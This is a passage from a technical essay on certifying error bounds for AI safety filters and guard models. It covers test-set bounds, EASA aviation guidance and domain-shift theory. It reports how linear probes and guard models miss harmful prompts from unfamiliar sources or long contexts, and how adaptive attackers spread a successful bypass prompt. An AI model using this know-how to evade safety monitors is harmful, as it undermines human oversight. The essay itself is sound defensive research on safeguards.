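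The harder case is a developer who decides what to change after seeing each result, because the next version then depends on the test set. The more the developer learns from each test, the looser the bound becomes. Suppose a colleague holds the 1,000 harmful examples and tells the developer only whether each version passes, which requires zero misses. The developer stops at the first pass or after ten attempts. Every result before the last is "fail", so the developer can follow only one sequence of at most ten versions. The ceiling is therefore 0.53%, the same as for a list fixed in advance.

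If the colleague instead reveals the number of misses each time, each of the 1,001 possible counts could lead to a different next version. The tenth version could then be any of about $10^{27}$ filters, and the ceiling on the miss rate after a test without misses rises to 6.3%. The true miss rate may be far lower, because few developers would adapt their filter to the counts so cleverly, but this argument cannot guarantee a rate below 6.3%.

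A developer who reads the missed examples and trains on them has turned them into training data. The next certificate then needs fresh examples.

Public test sets raise the same problem on a larger scale. BeaverTails has been public since 2023, so several companies may have compared versions of their guard models on its test examples, and none of them can count the versions the others tried. A private test set that nobody has used avoids this, but the public then has to trust whoever runs the test.

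### Certifying the miss rate

When harmful content is rare, a ceiling on the overall error rate does little to limit how much of it a filter misses. If 5% of traffic is harmful, a filter that misses every harmful pair could still meet a ceiling of 0.17, the lowest training-data certificate on BeaverTails.

Neyman-Pearson learning bounds the two kinds of error separately. It is named after a classical method for statistical tests, which fixes the highest acceptable rate of one error and then makes the other as rare as possible. That method assumes that the statistician knows the probability distribution of each class of data. *A Neyman-Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning* (Scott and Nowak, 2005) extends it to a learner who has only examples from each class. The paper caps the false alarm rate and minimises the miss rate, but a harmful-content filter can use the same theory to cap the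 miss rate and minimise the false alarm rate.

The developer first chooses the highest acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. From the filters in the class whose miss rate on the training data is at most $\alpha$ plus a small tolerance, training selects the one with the fewest false alarms. If $R_M$ is the true miss rate and $R_A$ the true false alarm rate, then with high probability the selected filter $\hat{f}$ satisfies

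$$R_M(\hat{f}) \leq \alpha + \varepsilon_M \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_A(\hat{f}) \leq R_A^* + \varepsilon_A$$

Here $R_A^*$ is the lowest false alarm rate of any filter in the class with a true miss rate of at most $\alpha$. Both penalties grow with the richness of the class. But $\varepsilon_M$ depends on the number of harmful examples and $\varepsilon_A$ on the number of harmless ones, so even a large sample gives a weak guarantee on misses if few of its examples are harmful.

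For linear rules on ten keywords, trained on 10,000 labelled pairs of which 500 are harmful, Vapnik's formula gives an overall penalty of 0.10. Calculated separately for each kind of example, the penalty is 0.10 for false alarms but 0.36 for misses. If a rule misses 5% of the harmful training pairs, the formula therefore certifies only that its true miss rate is at most 41%. If the developer instead kept those 500 harmful pairs out of training and the rule missed 25 of them, the test-set bound would certify a miss rate of at most about 7%.

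Many filters output a score and block content that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer. The developer can set this threshold with the same held-out harmful examples used to certify the miss rate. Suppose the developer wants a certified miss rate of 5% and has 1,000 harmful examples. The exact bound allows 38 misses, so the developer sets the threshold to let only the 38 lowest-scoring examples through. The bound remains valid even though the examples were used to pick the threshold. The threshold is too high only if fewer than 39 of the examples fall among the lowest-scoring 5% of all harmful content, which has less than a 5% chance of happening. With 100 examples the developer can allow only one miss, and with fewer than 59 no threshold that lets anything through can be certified at 5%.

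Unlike a certified overall error, a certified miss rate does not depend on what share of the traffic is harmful. If that share falls from 10% to 1% while the harmful content itself stays the same, the certificate still holds.

Getting enough harmful examples that represent real ones is difficult. If 5% of the traffic is harmful, annotators have to read about 60,000 randomly sampled conversations to find 3,000 harmful ones. Labeling only conversations that an existing filter has flagged would take less work, but that sample would leave out the harmful conversations that the existing filter misses. The new filter probably misses many of the same ones, so its measured miss rate would be too low.

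An average miss rate can also hide a high miss rate in a dangerous category. A filter could catch all hate speech and miss most instructions for making weapons. To certify a miss rate of at most 0.1% in each of the 14 BeaverTails categories, with 95% confidence that all 14 bounds hold, a developer would need to test about 5,600 harmful examples per category, and the filter would have to catch every one. That is about 79,000 examples in total, or somewhat fewer if some belong to several categories.

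### What the European aviation regulator accepts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is one of the few certifying bodies that have written down what evidence they expect about a learned model's error on new data. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The paper is guidance issued in anticipation of later rules, and EASA states that it is not yet definitive.

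One EASA objective is that "the applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." The applicant is the company seeking approval, and a generalisation bound is an upper limit on the gap between the model's error during development and its error in operation. EASA cites the 1971 paper by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and gives a bound based on VC dimension as an example. It concedes that for large models such as neural networks, the values are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

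The printed formula also wrongly leaves out the "+1" in Vapnik's version. This hardly matters for small classes, but for large ones the penalty never exceeds about 0.86, and it falls almost to zero when the VC dimension is twice the number of training examples. An applicant who used the formula as printed could "certify" a network that had memorised its training data.

EASA does not rule out sharper bounds for large models in the future. For now, it allows applicants to use the testing phase to obtain bounds that do not depend on the model's complexity. It notes that this requires a large test set in addition to the training set. In effect, EASA accepts the held-out method as proof where the VC bound fails. The objective sets no maximum gap, confidence level or minimum number of test examples, but elsewhere the paper has applicants define acceptable levels for their own use case.

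For safety-related uses, the test set must share no data points with the training data and should ideally consist of real data. Applicants must check the bound they promised against the test results and record the evidence. If they change the data or the training after a poor result, EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set, so that they need a new one. EASA also permits a simpler model with somewhat higher error, provided it meets the performance requirements, because simpler models may generalise better and are easier to explain.

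Much of this approach goes back to EASA's joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. EASA called the first report a major step towards "learning assurance", its term for evidence that a developer has handled the data and the training properly. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), describes a process in which developers choose a single model without using the test set and then evaluate it on that set. It allows developers to test several models on the same set if they control the tests carefully, since careless repetition would invalidate the guarantee. It also requires them to verify the model again after moving it to the hardware on the aircraft. The equivalent for a guard model would be to test the compressed version that a company runs. The report is not binding on EASA.

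EASA also commissioned a two-year research project to find out which bounds work in practice. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested some of them on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, detecting damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The bounds were precise for networks of moderate size but inconclusive for deep ones. Some bounds based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with performance on new data. The researchers recommend adding other evidence, such as statistical tests, simulations and an analysis of the remaining errors. They note that 95% accuracy means little unless one knows how the other 5% of cases are distributed. EASA does not necessarily share the contractors' conclusions.

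In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026, it opened for comment a third issue of the concept paper, which adds further AI techniques and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog essay on the draft's opening chapters, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system but still expects evidence that the model generalises to situations outside its training data. Also according to the essay, EASA cautiously allows ready-made models, including large language models, for uses of limited criticality after careful evaluation of their performance.

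In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that a regulator could ask applicants. These include how they verify that the model performs adequately and generalises, how they selected and labelled their data, whether the evidence covers abnormal and borderline conditions, and how they will detect worsening performance or drift in the incoming data after approval.

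## What happens when the data in use differ from the training data

Every certificate so far covers one fixed source of prompts and replies. That source changes once the filter is in use, because people raise new subjects, operators replace the chatbot, and some users look for wording that the filter lets through. A certificate for the old source does not bound the error rate after such a change, so developers have to test filters on data unlike their training data.

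### Simple classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Classical theory favours restricted classifiers such as linear probes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how well such classifiers transfer. They trained support vector machines to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, using the activations of seven language models at the end of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two public collections. Accuracy was between 98.8% and 100% on held-back prompts from the same collections, but much lower on three other collections.

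| Unfamiliar collection | Correct answer | Accuracy of the 14 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | "harmless" | 79.2% to 95.2% |
| AdvBench | "harmful" | 0.4% to 43.4% |
| HarmBench | "harmful" | 0% to 30.5% |

Every HarmBench prompt is harmful, so the probes' miss rate there was at least 69.5%. Using a larger language model did not help. With the same training data, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 29% of HarmBench prompts, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter version caught 13%.

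A certificate would not have revealed this. If a developer had tested such a probe on 200 held-back prompts and found one error, the test-set bound would have certified a true risk of at most 2.4%, but only for prompts drawn from the same mixture of collections as the training data.

Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned to detect. They kept the phrasing of harmful requests but replaced the harmful subject with a harmless one, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Probes trained on the original requests labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless versions "harmful". When a language model reworded the harmless versions, the share fell to between 0% and 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set with innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

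On familiar data, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases was right 84% to 100% of the time, and usually more than 95%, so high accuracy there is no evidence that a probe detects more than vocabulary and phrasing. Three of the same language models, when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, were right on at least 96.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could recognise the harm, but the probes had learned an easier rule that fitted the familiar prompts equally well.

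*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from probes on Llama 3.1 8B, with F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three collections of prompts. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) But each probe's test prompts came from the same collection as its training prompts, so the scores don't show whether the probe detects harm or just the collection's style.

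In a larger experiment, Fomin (2026, *When Benchmarks Lie*) combined 105,000 prompts from 18 public data sets and trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.997 on held-out prompts from the training sources. It was 0.912 when Fomin left one data set out of training and tested on it, repeating this for each data set in turn. On three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

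The drop in accuracy varied widely around the average, with a fall of 25 percentage points on one data set and 1 point on another. The probe trained without HarmBench detected 43% of its examples, and the one trained without AdvBench detected 91% of its examples. Both figures are well above those Wang and colleagues reported for the same language model, which suggests that varied training data help, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

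Fomin's results give only mixed support to the idea that a smaller hypothesis class transfers better. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.912 on unfamiliar data sets, compared with 0.841 for a small neural network on the same activations and 0.838 for a linear classifier on 131,072 features computed from them. On Gemma 3 27B, however, the classifier on the larger set of features was more accurate than the linear probe, at 76% against 68%. Seven standard methods for making classifiers less dependent on their training sources changed the results by less than 2 points, some for the worse.

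### Rankings transfer better than thresholds

A filter needs both a score and a threshold, and a change in the data can affect them very differently. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four language models using the 450 XSTest prompts, which include harmful and innocent questions. He then applied the probes, unchanged, to two successors of each model: the developer's chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model.

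The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees with further training, but the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before. Their AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, which Tsatsos had not used for training.

The thresholds did not transfer. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, and 38% to 68% when applied to the successor chatbots trained on written reasoning. So replacing the chatbot can raise the false alarm rate considerably even when the ranking hardly changes. This matters for certificates because they bound the error at one threshold.

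A developer can reset the threshold using fresh labelled examples from the new source and the test-set bound for the miss rate. If the classifier ranks the new examples poorly, the new threshold will produce more false alarms. The probes' AUC, a measure of ranking, was 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest but only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, where a classifier given only the text reached 0.64.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at Google DeepMind, where probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks failed on long ones. Training on long prompts would have raised the cost more than tenfold. One reason the probes failed is that many of them average their scores over the whole text, so a short harmful passage has little effect in a long prompt. The researchers designed probes that use the highest score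 instead.

This change builds in the prior knowledge that one harmful passage can make a whole prompt harmful. It improved accuracy on long prompts, which the training data did not contain. Handling other differences, such as conversations with several turns, also required varied training data. Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini.

Anthropic uses a two-stage filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). First, a linear probe reads the activations of the chatbot, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it generates a response. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned language model also examines the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two stages' scores. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage,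 and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues, because the Anthropic probe covers a narrow subject, reads replies as well as prompts, and had much more training data. In an earlier test on some 7,000 recorded attempts, the attack success rate against a probe that used every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 was about 1.4%. None of the people who wrote those attempts had contributed to the training data, so the test was stricter than one on randomly held-out examples, which would have put the same person's attempts in both the training and test data.

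Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for an earlier version of Anthropic's system to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the same threshold flagged 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic.

### Guard models on public and new prompts

Large guard models can lose as much accuracy as probes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones.

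However, about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% (135 of 145) of the new ones. A model that rarely flags anything will therefore look worse on the new prompts even if it catches the same share of harmful ones. Young's overall figures for harmful and harmless prompts are enough to separate this effect from any change in the share caught. The last two columns below are ranges because the paper does not state how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model got right.

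| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% to 85% | 37% to 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82% to 83% | 43% to 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21% to 22% | 19% to 27% |

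The mixture explains almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard, which went from catching nine in ten harmful prompts to about one in three. It explains the whole 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3 8B, which caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The three models in the table that did best on public prompts are the ones that actually got worse. Two models outside the table, ShieldGemma 2B and Nemotron Safety 8B, also got worse, each catching just under half of the harmful public prompts but only 19% to 30% of the new ones.

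Young's new prompts are a small sample, and Young chose styles that seemed likely to get past the filters. They show that guard models can fail badly on unfamiliar prompts, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often ordinary users will write such prompts.

*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper fall. Protectai-v2, a public detector with 184 million parameters, had an F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that partly overlapped with public data, but 0.000 on 200 prompts that Neves and colleagues describe as unseen. They take this as evidence that the detector had memorised public examples.

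A simpler explanation for much of the fall is that the 200 prompts test for harmful requests, whereas Protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that an AI system reads. A detector could do that job perfectly and still score zero on the prompts. Fomin found that ProtectAI's detector also caught 0% of harmful requests in the combined data.

The F1 score of zero also depends on the threshold. If half of the 200 prompts are harmful, as in the usual version of this test, a threshold low enough to flag every prompt would give an F1 score of 0.667. The detector's AUC was 0.600, so its scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than chance.

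### Contamination and shift

Contamination means that the training data included test examples or close copies of them. Like distribution shift, it can produce low error on public prompts and high error on new ones, but it affects a certificate differently.

Contamination invalidates the certificate even for the original data source, because the filter may have memorized the test answers, just as a frozen model may have seen the sample. Testing on fresh examples fixes this, and they can come from the same source.

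Under distribution shift, the certificate remains valid for the old source. Fresh examples from that source would only confirm the low error there, so the developer needs labelled examples from the new source to measure the classifier's error on it.

To distinguish contamination from distribution shift, the makers of a public test set could write new prompts the same way they wrote the originals. A guard model that did well on the original prompts but badly on the new ones would probably have trained on the originals. If it did well on both but badly on prompts from elsewhere, the cause would be shift. Neither Young nor Neves and colleagues ran this comparison, and Young acknowledges that the drop does not prove contamination.

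The same distinction shows that these failures do not count against the theory. To refute a risk bound, someone would have to draw many samples from a fixed source, compute 95% certificates without contamination, and find that clearly more than 5% were false for that source. None of these experiments did this. The probes had low error on fresh prompts from the training collections, which agrees with the theory. The experiments do refute the claim that a filter with a low certified error has learned to recognise harm in general, but no risk bound implies that claim.

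### A bound for a changed source

Theory can say something about a changed source if the developer knows how the two sources are related. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound for a classifier that learns from one source and works on another. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then sorts the mail of somebody new. Write $R_S$ for the true risk on the old source and $R_T$ for the true risk on the new one. Every filter $f$ in the hypothesis class satisfies

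$$R_T(f) \leq R_S(f) + \Delta + \lambda$$

- $\Delta$ is the distance between the sources. For any two filters in the class, one can compare how often they disagree on the old source and on the new one. The distance is the largest such difference over all pairs.
- $\lambda$ is the error of the best joint classifier. It is the lowest value of $R_S(g) + R_T(g)$ for any filter $g$ in the class.

To prove the bound, let $g$ be the best joint classifier. On the new source, $f$ errs only where $g$ errs or the two disagree, so $R_T(f)$ is at most $R_T(g)$ plus their rate of disagreement there. By the definition of $\Delta$, this rate is at most $\Delta$ higher than on the old source. The two disagree on the old source only where one of them errs, which happens at a rate of at most $R_S(f) + R_S(g)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

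A smaller class of filters can reduce the distance, because the maximum is taken over fewer pairs. But false prior knowledge may exclude every filter that works on both sources, which would increase $\lambda$.

The filter with ten policy questions illustrates both effects. Suppose the developer believes that only the number of warning signs matters, and so allows only counting rules, which block a response if it has at least $k$ signs. In both the old and new sources, half of the responses have no signs and are harmless, and 30% have two or more signs and are harmful, with the same combinations of signs in each source. The other 20% have exactly one sign, which is always a drug dose in the old source and always a named weapon in the new one. The drug-dose responses are harmful.

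| Rules allowed | Responses that only name a weapon | Distance $\Delta$ | Joint error $\lambda$ | Bound on new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rules | harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting rules | harmless talk about games | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All rules | harmful | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| All rules | harmless talk about games | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Training on the old source selects the rule that blocks any response with at least one sign, which makes no errors on that source. If the belief is true, this rule also makes no errors on the new source, and the restriction lowers the bound from 0.20 to 0. If all rules are allowed, the higher bound is correct, because the training data don't determine how to label a weapon on its own.

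If the belief is false, the counting rule blocks all the talk about games and has an error of 20%. The developer gets no warning, because the number of signs has the same distribution in both sources and the measured distance is therefore zero. If all rules had been allowed, the developer could have detected the change with unlabelled data. Under the restriction, the change affects a different term of the bound, which the developer can't measure without labels from the new source.

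*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) classes the last term as one that cannot be estimated, and finds such a term in all the main bounds of this kind. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that the term is zero if both data sources follow the same labelling rule and the hypothesis class contains that rule. Whether these conditions hold must be judged from prior knowledge. The first can fail, as it does when protectai-v2, a detector for planted instructions, is tested on harmful requests, because the two tasks follow different labelling rules.

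The distance between the training data and the data in use can be measured in principle, but the allowance for sampling error is large. With 300,000 unlabelled examples from each source and 95% confidence, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues adds 0.13 to the error bound for linear rules on ten keywords. It adds 2.4 for a linear probe on 4,096 activations, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

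For probes, the distance itself is probably large as well. A classifier that separates the two sources gives a lower bound on it. If a linear rule misclassifies 10% of each source, $\Delta$ is at least 0.8. Using the same activations as the probes, Fomin's linear classifier correctly identified a prompt's data set 89% of the time. A bound based on such a distance would be close to vacuous, although the probes' AUC fell by only 0.084 on average.

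Fomin's results also suggest that $\lambda$ is fairly small for linear probes. One probe trained on all the data sets together ranked prompts from all of them almost perfectly, so there is a linear rule that works on every source. But many linear rules fit the old sources, and the old data are not enough to determine which of them will work on the next one. Limiting the class to linear rules keeps the rule that works, but does not exclude enough of the rules that fail on new sources.

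A developer who has labels from the new source can measure $R_T$ directly and certify it with the test-set bound, which requires neither $\Delta$ nor $\lambda$. Ben-David and colleagues show how a developer with only a few such labels should weight the new examples against the more plentiful old ones in training, depending on the distance between the sources.

### People who adapt to the filter

A source of hostile prompts can still be fixed, as Egida's pool of attacks is. But people who see a filter's decisions can change what they send next. Each prompt then depends on the filter's earlier decisions, so the prompts are no longer independent and their source is no longer fixed.

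Suppose a filter lets through 10 of 1,000 harmful test prompts, which certifies a miss rate of at most 1.7%. On the first day of use, people make 1,000 harmful attempts and 10 succeed. Someone publishes one of the successful prompts, and the next day 500 of the 1,000 attempts are copies of it. All the copies get through, along with 5 of the other 500 attempts, so the miss rate is 50.5%. The filter has not changed, and the certificate was correct for prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

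Anthropic tests for this by paying people to attack its system. Cunningham and colleagues report about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, and one attack that met their criterion for high risk. The attempts were not independent draws from a fixed source, because the attackers learned from each failure and a later attacker could repeat the attack that worked. If the draws had been independent and the source fixed, the test-set bound would certify a success rate of at most 0.0024%. The test results are evidence of how much effort an attack takes, which a risk bound does not measure. Kramár and colleagues write that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

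Online learning theory can limit the number of mistakes a filter makes without assuming that prompts come from a fixed source. The filter labels one prompt at a time and then learns the correct label. An opponent who has seen all its earlier answers may choose the next prompt. Suppose the class contains $N$ rules, one of which is always right, and the filter takes a majority vote of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules were wrong, and the filter discards them. It therefore makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, however many prompts the opponent sends.

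Prior knowledge about the rule lowers the limit on mistakes here too. For the filter with ten policy questions, the limit is 1,024 mistakes if all rules are allowed, about 555 for monotone rules and 84 for linear ones. If no rule in the class is always right, a randomised version of the vote makes at most $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$ more mistakes than the best rule, in expectation, over $T$ prompts. For the linear rules and 100,000 prompts, this is about 1,700 extra mistakes, or 1.7% of prompts.

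The guarantee requires someone to supply the correct label after every prompt, including the ones the filter let through. It also limits only the number of mistakes, not their timing or seriousness, so one of the 84 mistakes could be letting through the most dangerous request the filter receives.

A low VC dimension is not enough for such a guarantee either. A filter that blocks any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold has a VC dimension of 1. But if the score is continuous, an opponent can keep choosing scores between the highest one known to be harmless and the lowest one known to be harmful and make every answer wrong. Rounding the score to 1,024 levels limits the filter to ten mistakes.

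Active learning reduces the number of labels needed because the filter selects which prompts a person labels. The filter keeps every rule that fits the labels so far. If all these rules give the same answer for a prompt, the filter uses that answer. Otherwise, a person labels the prompt. If the correct rule is among those the filter started with and the labels are right, the filter never makes a mistake, even against an opponent who adapts. When the developer can also choose prompts that split the remaining rules in half, ten labels are enough to find the right threshold among 1,024 levels.

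The two-stage filters at Google and Anthropic resemble this, since a probe sends only some cases to a second model that uses more compute. But the second model is also learned and can also be wrong, and there is no proof that either probe is right about the cases it decides itself.

Active learning works badly when the rules differ only in rare exceptions. Suppose the class contains one main rule and a million others, each making an exception for a different single prompt. If the main rule is correct, each label eliminates only one alternative, so confirming the main rule could take a million labels. A filter that allows for isolated exceptions anywhere would have to request a label for nearly every new prompt, but one that rules them out in advance again depends on a prior assumption that may be false.
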